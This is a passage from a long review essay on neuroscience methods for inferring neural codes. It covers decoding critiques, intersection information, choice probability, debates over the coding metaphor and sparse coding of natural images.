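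Because the dictum is a claim about strength of evidence, counterexamples alone cannot settle whether it is false. What matters is how much more often decoding succeeds in areas that represent a variable than in areas that don't:

odds after decoding = odds before × P(success | represented) / P(success | not represented)

Suppose, using invented figures, that decoding succeeds in 90% of areas that represent a variable and 10% of areas that do not. A success then raises the odds that an area represents the variable from even to 9 to 1. If greedy decoders raise the second figure to 60%, the same success gives odds of only 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60%. The results for motion suggest that the rate of misleading successes may be high, and the face patches show that some failures are misleading too. But Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein do not estimate either rate. Their cases show that a decoding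 result needs support from other evidence. Because these cases come almost entirely from fMRI, they are less convincing as evidence that the dictum is false for every kind of recording.

### The experimenter's labels

Gessell and colleagues turn the problem of confounded categories into a thought experiment. A neuroscientist trains a decoder to distinguish brain responses to living and non-living things, but dies before publishing. A colleague finds the pictures and the brain data, but not the labels. He notices that the pictures divide neatly into small and large things, and assumes that the experiment was about size. By coincidence, all the small things are living and all the large things are not. He trains a new decoder, which is exactly as accurate as the old one because it sorts the same patterns into the same two groups. She would have said that the patterns represent life, while he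 would say that they represent size.

A third researcher could separate the two ideas by showing people elephants and teaspoons. Gessell and colleagues agree that this is the right approach in practice, but argue that some further category could always fit the new data equally well. They compare this to W. V. Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and who can't tell from observation alone whether the word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts". In this general form the argument isn't specific to decoding, since any finite set of observations fits more than one hypothesis. Gessell and colleagues accept that versions of their challenges probably apply to almost any brain imaging method. They single out MVPA because its supporters have promised that it can reveal what a region represents.

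Brain activity patterns that distinguish categories of objects may reflect other properties that differ between those categories. In 2001 Haxby and colleagues distinguished patterns for faces, cats, houses, bottles and other objects in a region on the underside of the brain. Konkle and Oliva later found that patterns on the same surface depend on whether an object is larger or smaller than a person in real life, even when the pictures are the same size. Konkle and Caramazza then found that the patterns also depend on whether the object is an animal. The pattern that Haxby and colleagues associated with bottles might therefore reflect that bottles are small, or that they don't move.

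A decoder trained to separate two categories can also give misleading answers when it is tested on something new. For example, a decoder trained to tell cats from dogs can't use features they share, such as fur and domestic life, so it may rely on whether an animal is friendly or aloof. It could then confidently label a friendly-looking teddy bear as a dog, but give an uncertain answer for a rabbit that is equally friendly and aloof, even though the rabbit has more in common with cats and dogs. Similarly, if a decoder in a memory experiment gives an uncertain answer between two items, the person may have recalled both or neither. Adding a neutral category to the training data helps, but the researcher still doesn't know which features the decoder uses to identify "neutral".

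Many philosophers also expect representations to be capable of error. A fuel gauge can show that there is petrol in an empty tank, whereas a tree's rings only correlate with its age. Suppose the living-or-non-living decoder classifies a participant's brain response to a cow as "non-living". The brain may have mistaken the cow for an object, it may have correctly registered that the cow is large, or the decoder may have made an error. Gessell and colleagues argue that the decoder's output does not favour any of these interpretations. A reviewer suggested looking at trials on which participants made mistakes, but Gessell and colleagues were sceptical because people also make mistakes when they are tired or press the wrong button.

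Researchers can avoid crude categories by describing each stimulus with a list of features. They might rate words for how strongly they evoke colour, sound, movement and so on, learn how each feature affects each voxel, and use this to predict the brain's response to new words. But good predictions don't show that the brain represents words in terms of those features, as the example of number systems illustrates.

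Brain activity might be predictable from ratings of colour and sound even if the brain represents words in some other format that happens to be related to those ratings. Number systems provide an analogy. The numbers from 0 to 99,999 can be written as five decimal digits, standing for the features of a stimulus, or as 17 binary digits, standing for the activity of 17 voxels. A linear regression fitted to 90% of the numbers can then predict the binary patterns of the remaining 10,000 from their decimal digits. If we rank those 10,000 numbers by how closely their true patterns match a prediction, the correct number ranks above about 70% of the others on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The regression can do this even though the binary patterns contain no decimal digits, because the two systems are related. For example, the leading binary digit is 1 for every number from 65,536 upwards,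 so it is more likely to be 1 when the first decimal digit is high.

### Behaviour as a check on the decoder

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein agree that decoding is better evidence of what the brain represents when the decoded information also predicts behaviour. They mention that Williams and colleagues compared correct and incorrect trials to narrow down which information might guide behaviour. But they don't think predicting behaviour is enough. Haynes and Rees found that activity in V1 predicted whether people were experiencing a visual illusion, and Kok and colleagues found that the effects of expectation on V1 predicted performance. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein think that in such cases early processing affects later processing, which in turn determines what people do. Because V1 mainly represents simple features such as brightness and orientation, they would not take decoding an object's category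 from V1 as evidence that V1 represents categories, even if the result also predicted behaviour.

This reply depends on separating representation from causal influence. Removing the retina's information about faces would change a person's behaviour, so in that sense the brain uses it, but hardly anyone would say that the retina represents faces. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein want evidence that the information, where researchers decode it, is already in a format that can guide behaviour.

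Their remedy is to compare the distances between activity patterns with a psychological model of how people make judgements. Psychologists have long described objects as points in a space, with similar objects close together, and used the distances to predict how people will sort them. Sha and colleagues asked people to rate the similarity of many animals and objects, then looked for brain areas where the distances between activity patterns matched the ratings. In those areas, the patterns seemed to vary gradually from less to more animal-like things, with no sharp division between animals and objects.

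Another version uses the distance between a response r and a linear decoder's boundary:

distance = |w·r + b| / ‖w‖

Signal detection theory, the standard model of decisions based on noisy evidence, predicts that people answer quickly when the evidence is far from the boundary between two answers and slowly when it is close. Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues found this pattern in two studies in which people categorised objects. People tended to respond faster the further the brain response was from the decoder's boundary. *Decoding the Brain* argues that it is implausible to call such information badly formatted, because its format predicts the behaviour.

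The remedy is an improvement, but it is open to the objection that its proponents raise against ordinary predictions of behaviour, which is that a region may carry information that merely correlates with the information the brain uses. Suppose some pictures are clearer than others, and clarity both increases the distance from the boundary in one area and speeds up a decision made in another. If clarity accounts for half the variance in each measure, distance and reaction time will have a correlation of −0.5, even though the first area has no effect on the decision. Similarly, an area that merely receives a copy of another area's activity would have the same distances between patterns and would match people's similarity ratings equally well.

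Matching a graded psychological model does exclude some explanations that a simple accuracy score leaves open. If a decoder had found an irrelevant difference between the categories, there would be no particular reason to expect its distances to predict how long people take to decide. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein claim little more than this, writing that such studies "help point the way forward" but do not suffice for conclusions about representation. Gessell and colleagues think stronger conclusions will probably require interventions, such as stimulating neurons with electricity or light, and a theory to interpret them. For example, under predictive coding, a V1 neuron that fires for a vertical edge may signal that the edge was unexpected. Stimulating the neuron could show that it affects what an animal does, but not whether it signals the edge itself or that the edge was unexpected.

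### Prediction and function

Neuroscientists often infer a mental process, such as feeling pain, from brain activity. Weiskopf's *What Decoding Can't Do* divides these reverse inferences into two kinds. A predictive reverse inference requires only that the activity be a reliable sign of the process, as smoke is of fire. A functional reverse inference requires that the activity carry out the process. This distinction helps explain why successful decoding can still disappoint its critics, because it can support the first kind of inference without supporting the second.

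Prediction is enough for some purposes. An engineer building a prosthetic arm wants the decoder to move the arm where the patient intends, and *Decoding the Brain* observes that researchers in this field pay little attention to whether their decoders resemble anything in the brain. The problem arises when researchers treat a good prediction as evidence about what a region is for. Weiskopf cites a study that decoded reinforcement, the processing of rewards and penalties, from 30% of all voxels, spread across almost every major division of the brain. A researcher could use any of these voxels to predict whether someone had just won or lost, but it would be absurd to conclude that processing rewards is the function of nearly the whole brain.

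Tuning a decoder for higher accuracy can also make the map of its weights less stable and harder to interpret biologically. That tradeoff is sensible for prediction but bad for finding the regions responsible. Weiskopf's most basic objection is that decoders have no built-in causal direction, so they would work just as well on a side effect that the rest of the brain ignores.

### The coding metaphor

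These critics accept that the brain has population codes and doubt only that decoders reveal them. Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, goes further and argues that the idea of a neural code is itself misleading. The metaphor suggests a chain in which the world produces a stimulus, some neurons encode it, and others decode the message and act on it. Brette thinks causation in the brain is circular, because neurons affect one another in both directions and the animal's movements change what it senses next. On this view, neurons affect other cells through spikes at particular moments, and experimenters calculate spike counts only afterwards.

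Brette also argues that neural codes depend on details of the experiment that the spikes do not carry. For example, the tuning of V1 neurons changes with the task an animal is performing. An experimenter who knows the task can work out what a count of 20 spikes means, but the count alone does not identify the task. This objection is strongest for single neurons. A large population might carry information about both the task and the stimulus, as the mixed neurons in prefrontal cortex do, and a downstream area could then use both.

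Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, reply to the part of the argument that concerns causes. They take Brette to say that only a whole organism can have a function, so it makes no sense to give some neurons the job of encoding and others the job of decoding. They point out that biologists routinely assign functions to parts, as when they say that the heart circulates blood and the kidneys clean it. They also accuse Brette of confusing the structure of a concept with the structure of the thing it describes. Encoding and decoding can be sequential steps in an analysis even if the mechanism that performs them contains loops. Finally, they argue that scientists often approximate circular systems successfully by repeatedly calculating a series of simple one-way steps.

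Brette (2019), in *Neural coding*, answers with the example of three gears, each meshed with the other two. Any two of them could turn together, but all three are stuck. Studying the gears in pairs would never reveal the problem, and Brette thinks Barack and Jaegle overlook this in their point about approximation.

The example supports a narrower conclusion than Brette draws from it. Touching gears turn in opposite directions, so if gear A turns clockwise, gear B must turn anticlockwise and gear C clockwise. But C also touches A, which would then have to turn anticlockwise. We found this contradiction by applying only the relation between pairs, repeatedly around the loop, which is the kind of procedure Barack and Jaegle recommend. The example does show that studying each pair separately and ignoring the loop can lead to serious errors. Most decoding experiments ignore the loop, because the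 experimenter chooses a stimulus, records the response and leaves out whatever the animal would have done next.

A second example from Brette poses a problem for interventions as well as decoders. An office has twelve employees and ten parking spaces. People who arrive early always find a space, and anyone who starts arriving earlier will find one too. Observation and experiment therefore both support the claim that arriving early causes people to find a space. The boss concludes that everyone should get up earlier, but two people would still have nowhere to park. The causal claim is true of each employee when the others stay the same, but it doesn't explain how the car park works as a whole. Similarly, changing the activity of a few neurons might alter an animal's behaviour without revealing how the whole circuit produces it.

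Brette's most telling example comes from hearing. People and many other mammals locate high-pitched sounds largely by comparing their loudness at the two ears. Researchers found neurons in the lateral superior olive, in the brainstem, whose firing rate tracked this difference, and for decades they believed that these neurons encoded it. In 2018 Franken and colleagues discovered that earlier experimenters had mistakenly recorded from interneurons, which are local cells, instead of the principal neurons, which send signals to other areas. The experimenters had missed the principal neurons because these fire only briefly when a sound comes from one side. Brette argues that the coding metaphor made the mistake so persuasive. The case at least clearly shows that neurons can carry the expected information without being the ones that pass it on. But the experimenters could have kept the idea of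 a code and still avoided the mistake by checking where the neurons they recorded sent their signals.

Brette accepts some uses of the coding metaphor. Visual signals have to pass through the bottleneck of the optic nerve, so it is reasonable to ask how efficiently the nerve transmits them. The disagreement is mainly about what happens deeper in the brain. De Wit and colleagues, who also commented on Brette's original article, suggested that neuroscientists should ask what the brain might be able to decode from neural activity instead of what an experimenter can decode. Brette rejects this too, because decoding means turning a signal back into the original message, and the brain does not turn its activity back into angles and directions. But the brain does move the eyes and limbs, and we can ask which features of neural activity determine those movements without supposing that anything inside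 the brain reconstructs the stimulus.

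## The case for defining a neural code by what the animal reads out

In *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception by Combining Statistics, Intervention, and Behavior*, Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) propose defining a neural code as the set of features of neural activity that carry information about the stimulus and that the animal uses to guide its behaviour. A feature can be almost any measurable property of the activity, such as the firing rate of a group of neurons, the time of one neuron's first spike or a weighted sum across a population. This definition excludes information that the animal does not use, even if a computer can decode it accurately.

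The proposal joins two lines of research that had been mostly separate, one on how stimuli change neural activity and the other on how neural activity changes choices. Stimuli may change features of the activity that don't affect choices. For example, the exact timing of a neuron's spikes might reveal more about a stimulus than their number does, but downstream neurons might respond only to the number. Panzeri and colleagues also allow for activity that affects performance without giving the animal information about the stimulus, such as a signal that keeps it attentive. They call such activity permissive, and activity that supplies the stimulus information instructive. They expect to find the code only in instructive activity.

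Under this definition, a neural code depends on the task. A monkey reporting the colour of moving dots may ignore activity that it would need for reporting their direction. The same activity could therefore be part of the code in one task but not the other.

### Two boundaries in one plane

Suppose an animal sees a green or a blue light, and earns a reward by moving left for green and right for blue. A researcher records two features of its neural activity, r₁ and r₂, and plots each trial as a point in a plane. The sensory boundary is the line that best separates green trials from blue ones. The decision boundary is the line that best separates trials on which the animal moved left from trials on which it moved right. The animal makes the best use of these features when the two lines coincide, and loses some of the information when they cross at an angle.

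Panzeri and colleagues give an example in which the readout loses all the information about colour. Let r₁ and r₂ be the times at which two neurons fire their first spike after the light appears. Both neurons fire earlier for green than for blue, so the sum r₁ + r₂ predicts the colour well. But the downstream neurons have no record of when the light appeared and can detect only which neuron fired first, so the animal's choice depends on r₁ − r₂. The boundary that separates the colours is then at right angles to the boundary that separates the animal's choices. Each neuron's timing predicts both the colour and the choice, yet the animal is right only half the time.

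The angle between the boundaries determines how much the animal loses. If the noise is equally large in every direction, and the animal sets its threshold midway between the two stimuli and adds no noise of its own, then

d′ of the animal = d′ of the best decoder × cos θ

where θ is the angle. For a best d′ of 2, the decoder is right on 84% of trials. The animal matches it when θ is zero, but is right on 76% of trials at 45 degrees and 50% at 90 degrees. The animal in the earlier two-neuron example, which relied on the worse of its two neurons, had boundaries about 79 degrees apart. The cosine of that angle is 0.196, which reduces the decoder's d′ of 2.55 to the animal's 0.5.

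Averages over many trials can hide such a mismatch. Researchers often make a task harder in steps and check whether a decoder's accuracy falls in parallel with the animal's. Panzeri and colleagues add a third feature to their example, the number of spikes, and suppose that the animal's choices use only the stimulus information in this count. Making the colours harder to tell apart degrades the spike times and the spike count together, so a decoder that reads the spike times will get worse at the same rate as the animal, even though the animal doesn't use the colour information in them. Majaj and colleagues' comparison of decoders with people has the same weakness.

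Single trials can reveal whether the animal uses the information a decoder finds in spike times. On some green trials, the spike times will by chance look like those for blue. If the animal relies on spike times, it should make more mistakes on those trials. Panzeri and colleagues' simplest measure is therefore the proportion of trials on which the decoder identifies the stimulus correctly and the animal also chooses correctly. If the decoder is right on 80% of trials and the animal on 75%, both would be right on 60% if their successes were unrelated. If both are right on 70% instead, their successes tend to occur together.

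### Intersection information

This simple measure depends on which decoder the researcher picks and discards everything about the neural response except the decoder's best guess. *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant for behavior* (Pica, Piasini and colleagues, 2017) replaces it with intersection information, which is measured in bits and needs no decoder. Intersection information is the part of the response's information about the stimulus that also informs the animal's choice.

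Ordinary mutual information relates two variables, but this question involves three: the stimulus S, the response R and the choice C. Pica and colleagues use a method called partial information decomposition, which divides what S and R together reveal about C into four parts. One part is available from either of them, one only from S, one only from R, and one only from the combination. The part available from either is the shared information, which they write as SI(C: S, R). To calculate it, they consider every joint distribution q that leaves the relation between S and C and the relation between R and C as they were in the data, and find the largest value of

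I_q(S;R) − I_q(S;R|C)

Shared information about the choice can be above zero even when the neuron's response has nothing to do with the stimulus, so it is not enough on its own to measure the stimulus information an animal reads out. Suppose that an animal presses a lever only when a light is on and the animal is alert, and that a neuron fires whenever the animal is alert. The light and the alertness are independent, and each is present on half the trials. The light alone provides 0.31 bits about whether the animal will press, and so does the neuron. Because the light and the neuron have the same statistical relation to the press, the calculation counts all 0.31 bits as shared, even though the neuron's firing provides no information about the light.

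Pica and colleagues therefore also calculate the information about the stimulus that the response and the choice share, and take the smaller of the two results:

II(S;R;C) = min{ SI(C: S, R), SI(S: R, C) }

In the lever example the second quantity is zero, so the intersection information is zero too. The measure can never exceed the information the response carries about the stimulus, I(S;R), or about the choice, I(R;C), or the information the stimulus carries about the choice, I(S;C). Adding a second feature to the response can never lower the measure.

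Suppose the stimulus is one of two equally likely pictures, and the animal ignores it and presses one of two buttons at random, with equal probability. The neural response consists of two binary signals, one that copies the picture and one that copies the choice. The response then carries one bit about the stimulus and one bit about the choice, the maximum possible for each. Because the choice is independent of the picture, I(S;C) is zero, so by these bounds intersection information must also be zero.

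The measure cannot be used to determine whether the recorded response affects the animal's choice, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose the animal identifies the picture using another part of the brain and presses the correct button on 75% of trials. The recorded response still contains copies of both the picture and the choice, but it still has no effect on anything.

| | Choice ignores the picture | Choice matches the picture on 75% of trials |
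|---|---|---|
| Stimulus information, I(S;R) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Choice information, I(R;C) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information between stimulus and choice, I(S;C) | 0 | 0.19 bits |
| Intersection information | 0 | 0.19 bits |

Intersection information reaches the maximum its bounds allow, even though the animal would behave the same way without this response. Pica and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish activity that passes stimulus information on to the choice from activity that merely correlates with it. A value of zero is therefore evidence against a candidate code, but a positive value doesn't confirm that the animal uses it.

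Pica and colleagues applied the measure to two sets of recordings. In the first, rats used their whiskers to tell textures apart, and were right about 77% of the time, while researchers recorded from 299 neurons in the part of the cortex that processes touch. Pica and colleagues compared the millisecond timing of these neurons' spikes with their rate over tens of milliseconds. In the second, mice reported whether a sound came from the left or right by turning in a virtual maze. Here they compared the auditory cortex with the posterior parietal cortex, an area that links the senses to movement. The table gives averages in thousandths of a bit.

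| | Rat, spike timing | Rat, spike rate | Mouse, auditory cortex | Mouse, parietal cortex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus information | 9 | 8.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Choice information | 16 | 3 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| Intersection information | 7 | 3 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Intersection as a share of stimulus information | about 80% | about 30% | 24% | 73% |

Intersection information favours spike timing over rate in the rats, and the parietal cortex over the auditory cortex in the mice. Stimulus information alone would not have separated timing from rate and would, if anything, have favoured the auditory cortex. But the quantities are tiny and hard to estimate. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2025), who include intersection information in their software toolbox *MINT*, warn that estimates from a limited number of trials contain a systematic error that can be as large as the true value. Pica and colleagues corrected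 for this error, but a ratio of two such small numbers remains uncertain.

The rat result is also only a hypothesis about what the animal uses. Panzeri and colleagues describe a different whisker task, in which mice reported the position of a pole. Both the timing and the rate of spikes in the mice's neurons carried stimulus and choice information. O'Connor and colleagues then used light to drive the neurons. Changing the firing rate made mice respond as though they had touched a pole that was not there, but adding precise timing made no further difference. The two tasks may call for different codes, but recordings alone would have made timing look like a good candidate in both.

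### Errors and ignored evidence

Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) had applied similar reasoning to errors in a brain-imaging study. They scanned people sorting objects into categories and compared the fMRI patterns on correct and incorrect trials. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* presents this comparison as a way to find out whether the rest of the cortex receives the information that an experimenter can extract. Patterns in early visual areas and in the lateral occipital complex, a region that responds strongly to objects, both distinguished the categories. But the category pattern was stronger on correct trials only in the lateral occipital complex.

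The early visual areas serve as a control, because if people had made mistakes by blinking or looking away, the category pattern should have weakened there too. A lapse of attention is harder to exclude, because it could weaken the pattern in the lateral occipital complex and separately cause the error. The location of the effect also varies between studies. *Multivariate Patterns in Object-Selective Cortex Dissociate Perceptual and Physical Shape Similarity* notes that Williams and colleagues found the link with performance in LO, the rear part of the complex, but not in another part called pFs. In its own experiment, activity in pFs matched how similar people judged shapes to be, but activity in LO did not. The paper suggests that sorting objects into very different categories and judging fine differences in shape may draw on different parts of the region. That explanation fits Panzeri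 and colleagues' view that a code belongs to a task.

People who have formed an opinion tend to give less weight to evidence against it. In *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025) used intersection information to choose between two explanations of this bias. People might register the contrary evidence less precisely, or they might register it normally but use it less.

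Thirty people watched twelve small discs appear one after another at different angles around the centre of a screen. The angles varied randomly about a hidden average, which people estimated with a joystick at the end of the sequence. After the sixth disc, they judged whether the average lay to the left or right of a reference line. In a control condition, they made no judgement and instead received a cue that was correct 75% of the time. The researchers recorded the brain's magnetic fields with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which tracks rapid changes in activity much better than fMRI does.

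Discs that came straight after the judgement influenced the final estimate more if they agreed with it. A cue had a similar but weaker effect. The researchers measured how much information the activity in each brain area carried about each disc's position and about the final estimate, and the intersection of the two. They concentrated on visual areas in the parietal cortex, where information about a disc peaked about 150 milliseconds after it appeared. Discs that contradicted the earlier judgement were still precisely encoded there, but this information contributed less to the estimate. Park and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from selective readout. They add that people might be able to correct for it, since the evidence is still in the brain.

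The drop in intersection information would not have been surprising on its own, because intersection information can't exceed the information that a disc's position carries about the final estimate, and people's behaviour had already shown that this was lower for contradictory discs. The evidence against the rival explanation is that encoding did not fall as well. However, MEG could have missed a loss of precision, because it combines the activity of very large numbers of neurons. The result also doesn't show that the final estimate depended on the parietal cortex, which might have held a copy of information that the brain used elsewhere.

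### Choice probability

Correct and incorrect trials often differ in the stimulus, because animals make more mistakes when the stimulus is weak. Choice probability avoids this problem by holding the stimulus fixed. Suppose a monkey sees the same faint motion many times and sometimes reports "left" and sometimes "right". A researcher records from a neuron that fires more for rightward motion, then picks one "right" trial and one "left" trial at random. The choice probability is the chance that the neuron fired more on the "right" trial, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the neuron's activity doesn't predict the choice, and a value of 1 means it predicts the choice perfectly.

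Many researchers initially read a choice probability above 0.5 as a sign that the neuron influences the decision. A neuron's firing varies by chance, and if downstream areas count its spikes as evidence for rightward motion, a few extra spikes should make the monkey more likely to choose "right". Consistent with this reading, neurons that better distinguish the stimuli tend to have higher choice probabilities. Pletenev, Born and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing Choice Probability*, confirmed this pattern in 150 estimates from 59 studies of macaques. After they allowed for differences in neurons' sensitivity, choice probabilities were very similar across tasks and brain areas, except in V1, where they were lower.

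But shared noise can also raise the choice probability of a neuron that the animal ignores, as in the earlier two-neuron example. *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements in extrastriate visual cortex* sets out the two rival sources in its title. If the noise follows bell curves and the animal makes each choice equally often, a neuron whose activity has a correlation of ρ with the signal that determines the choice has a choice probability of

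CP = ½ + (2/π) × arctan( ρ / √(2 − ρ²) )

Neuron 1 in that example has a noise correlation of 0.2, so the formula gives it a choice probability of about 0.59. Choice probabilities in sensory cortex are typically below 0.6, so an unused neuron could look like an ordinary contributor to the decision.

The decision might also influence the neuron. Nienborg and Cumming (2009) looked for this in monkeys that judged the depth of a randomly fluctuating pattern. Fluctuations early in the trial affected the monkeys' choices more than later ones did. If choice probability came only from the neurons' influence on the decision, it should have faded too, but it persisted to the end of the trial. Probably, once a monkey had begun to favour one answer, signals from other parts of the brain altered the activity of its sensory neurons. Goris and colleagues (2017) recorded from V1 and V2 while two monkeys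 judged orientation. Both monkeys performed well, but only one had choice-related activity, and that monkey was less likely to choose a neuron's preferred orientation when the neuron fired more. The effect appeared late in the trial and reached V2 before V1, as expected of a signal travelling back towards the eye.

Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017), in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons*, identify a flaw in how researchers usually calculate choice probability. Researchers first have to establish which stimulus a neuron prefers, and they often use recordings made during the task. Consider a neuron that receives no sensory input but fires more whenever the monkey chooses "right". Because the monkey is usually correct, the neuron will fire more on trials with rightward motion. A researcher will conclude that it prefers rightward motion, and will then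 find that it fires more before choices in favour of that direction. Its choice probability is bound to exceed 0.5 because the choice signal itself determined the preference.

To separate the two influences, Zaidel and colleagues modelled each neuron's firing rate as

firing rate = a × heading + b × choice + constant

The monkeys reported whether their heading, the direction in which they were moving, was to the left or right of straight ahead. Either a platform moved them or a display imitated what a moving observer would see. The recordings came from two areas, MSTd and VIP, whose neurons appear similarly tuned to heading. In MSTd most of this tuning came from the stimulus, but in VIP it came mainly from the monkey's choice. In almost every data set, a neuron's preferred heading did not help to predict its preferred choice. Some VIP neurons fired more for leftward headings but also more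 for "right" choices, which is inconsistent with the animal treating their spikes as evidence of leftward movement.

Silencing MSTd made the monkeys' judgements of heading worse, but silencing VIP did not. Choice probabilities are higher in VIP than in MSTd, so a researcher who relied on them would draw the opposite conclusion, that VIP contributes more to the decision. Researchers still dispute, however, what similar experiments in LIP, a neighbouring parietal area, show about its role in decisions.

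These findings do not show that every choice signal comes from feedback. Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses*, analyse a general model in which signals can run in both directions, and suggest measuring how a neuron's relation to choice changes with the stimulus instead of reducing it to one number. Pletenev and colleagues found that stimulus duration affects choice probability, which they take as evidence against models in which signals only run forward. How much each direction contributes in a given brain area remains uncertain.

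### Choice signals in MT and V4 after inactivation

In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the contributions by stopping the local neurons from firing. Two of their four macaques judged the direction of moving dots while electrodes recorded from the motion area MT. The other two judged whether a noisy pattern was circular or radial during recordings from V4. In each of 14 sessions, the researchers recorded before and after injecting muscimol, a drug that silences neurons near the injection.

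Silenced neurons don't spike, so the researchers couldn't use spikes to calculate a choice probability. They instead used the local field potential, a voltage that reflects the combined activity around an electrode, including signals arriving from elsewhere. This voltage persisted after the injection, although its response to the stimulus was 76% weaker. They calculated a choice probability for the power in each of its frequency bands between 50 and 250 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared.

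| Frequency band | Before muscimol | After muscimol |
|---|---|---|
| High gamma (70–150 Hz) | 0.521 | 0.501 |
| Low gamma (30–70 Hz) | 0.526 | 0.521 |

The monkeys performed worse after the injections, so both areas normally contribute to these tasks. The researchers compared trials with equally good performance before and after the injections, so that the change in difficulty would not affect the choice probabilities. The high-gamma choice signal disappeared when the neurons fell silent, while the low-gamma signal barely changed. Hou and colleagues conclude that high-gamma activity is consistent with a causal influence on the decision, and that the low-gamma signal reflects something else.

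The low-gamma result is more informative. Neurons that don't fire can't influence a choice, so a choice signal that remains when they are silenced must come from outside the silenced tissue. The source could be feedback from areas that make the decision or, as the researchers acknowledge, variation shared with another sensory area that does influence the choice. The high-gamma result is weaker evidence because high-gamma power closely follows local spiking. Silencing the neurons would remove any choice signal in that spiking, even one that came from feedback.

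Timing did not distinguish the signals. Before the injections, choice signals emerged after about 101 milliseconds in high gamma and 110 in low gamma, a difference that was not statistically reliable. This is a problem for the common assumption that early choice signals come from the senses and late ones from feedback, at least when stimuli are as brief as they were here (67 milliseconds in the MT experiment and 200 in the V4 experiment). Hou and colleagues also found a third influence at frequencies below 30 Hz. Even before the stimulus appeared, choice probability in this range depended on whether the monkey had been rewarded on the previous trial.

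### Use as one dimension of representation

Pohl and colleagues, whose spillover example appeared earlier, give downstream use a place in a wider scheme. They argue that neuroscientists who claim that activity r represents a feature s appeal to four kinds of evidence, and that a strong case usually needs many studies that cover all four. Three of these dimensions have formulas, in which n stands for other features of the situation:

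- Sensitivity: I(s;r) / H(s), the proportion of the uncertainty about the feature that the activity removes.
- Specificity: I(s;r) / H(r), the proportion of the activity's variation that carries information about the feature.
- Invariance: 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s), which is 1 if other features have no effect on the activity once the feature of interest is fixed.

The response with two binary signals, one for the picture and one for the choice, identifies the picture every time, so its sensitivity to the picture is 1. Its specificity is only 0.5 because half of its variation reflects the choice.

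The fourth dimension, functionality, is whether later processes in the brain get their information about the feature from this activity. Pohl and colleagues do not give a formula for it, because it is a claim about causes. They regard intersection information as better evidence of functionality than separate measurements of stimulus and choice information, but they prefer experiments that change the activity directly without changing the stimulus or the task.

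In these terms, the decoder's dictum treats evidence of sensitivity as if it were strong evidence of representation. The scheme also clarifies what researchers disagree about. For instance, parietal neurons respond to the number of items in a display, and silencing number-sensitive neurons in monkeys stopped them from responding to number. These findings are good evidence of sensitivity and functionality. But in some experiments the parietal response to number also depended on the size of the items, so researchers still disagree about invariance, that is, whether the area represents number itself or a mixture of number and size.

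John Krakauer and William Ramsey think that this scheme sets the standard too low. According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary of their argument in *Intro to the Symposium* (which refers to a 2024 version of Pohl and colleagues' paper), a state that passes such tests may be only a "causal mediator", a link in a chain of causes. For example, the metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms, responds to little else, and switches off the heating. It would score well on all four dimensions, but we can explain everything it does without saying that it represents the temperature. Krakauer and Ramsey want evidence of how higher-level computations use a state before anyone calls it a representation.

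Kenneth Aizawa, another critic of the scheme, argues that scientists can also justify positing a representation because it best explains behaviour, without first showing that any recorded activity varies with the feature. Mace, in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, objects that researchers have said too little about which brain structures or processes are supposed to do the representing. The variable r could stand for spikes, chemical changes or whole patterns of activity, and the formulas don't specify which.

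Pohl and colleagues say their aim was to organise how neuroscientists study representation, not to settle what a representation is. Krakauer and Ramsey's objection therefore applies more to the word "representation" than to the measurements. It weakens Panzeri and colleagues' narrower proposal even less, because they define a neural code as a causal mediator that carries stimulus information to the animal's choice, whether or not it also deserves to be called a representation.

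## The case for inferring the code from the statistics of natural images

Decoding experiments start from a variable the researcher chooses, such as the direction of moving dots or the category of a picture. Another line of research starts from the images that animals see. Researchers work out which code would describe those images most efficiently, then check whether neurons respond as that code predicts. They don't have to label the stimuli, so their categories can't distort the result in the way Gessell and colleagues describe. But they do have to decide what counts as efficient, and much of the dispute is about that decision.

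### Barlow's argument for few active neurons

Neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar brightness, and an edge at one point usually continues at the next. Images are therefore redundant, meaning that one part predicts much of the rest. In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed five "dogmas" about neurons and perception, listed in Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*. One is that the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as it can "with the minimum number of active neurons". Another is that development and experience match neurons to redundant patterns. For example, one neuron that fires for a whole edge can replace many neurons that each fire for one point along it.

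*Unsupervised Learning* (Barlow, 1989) added a reason that concerns learning more than economy. If the elements of a code are statistically independent, so that knowing the activity of one doesn't help predict the others, an animal can more easily form associations with combinations of them. If two independent elements are each active for 1% of images, they should both be active in one image out of 10,000. An animal that finds them active together much more often has learned something about the world.

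Sparse coding means describing each input with a few active elements from a large dictionary. It lies between a dense code, in which most neurons respond to most images, and a local code, in which each neuron responds to only one image. With 1,000 neurons, a local code can distinguish 1,000 images, while a sparse code with five neurons active at a time can distinguish about 8 trillion, the number of ways to choose five neurons from 1,000.

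### Olshausen and Field's model

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether sparse coding could explain the neurons in V1. Many of these are simple cells, which respond to a particular arrangement of light and dark within a small part of the visual field, called the receptive field. Simple cells are localised, oriented and bandpass (responsive to detail at a particular scale). Earlier learning algorithms had not produced a full set of filters with all three properties.

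The model treats a patch of an image, I(x, y), as a weighted sum of dictionary elements φᵢ(x, y), each of which is itself a small picture:

I(x, y) ≈ Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

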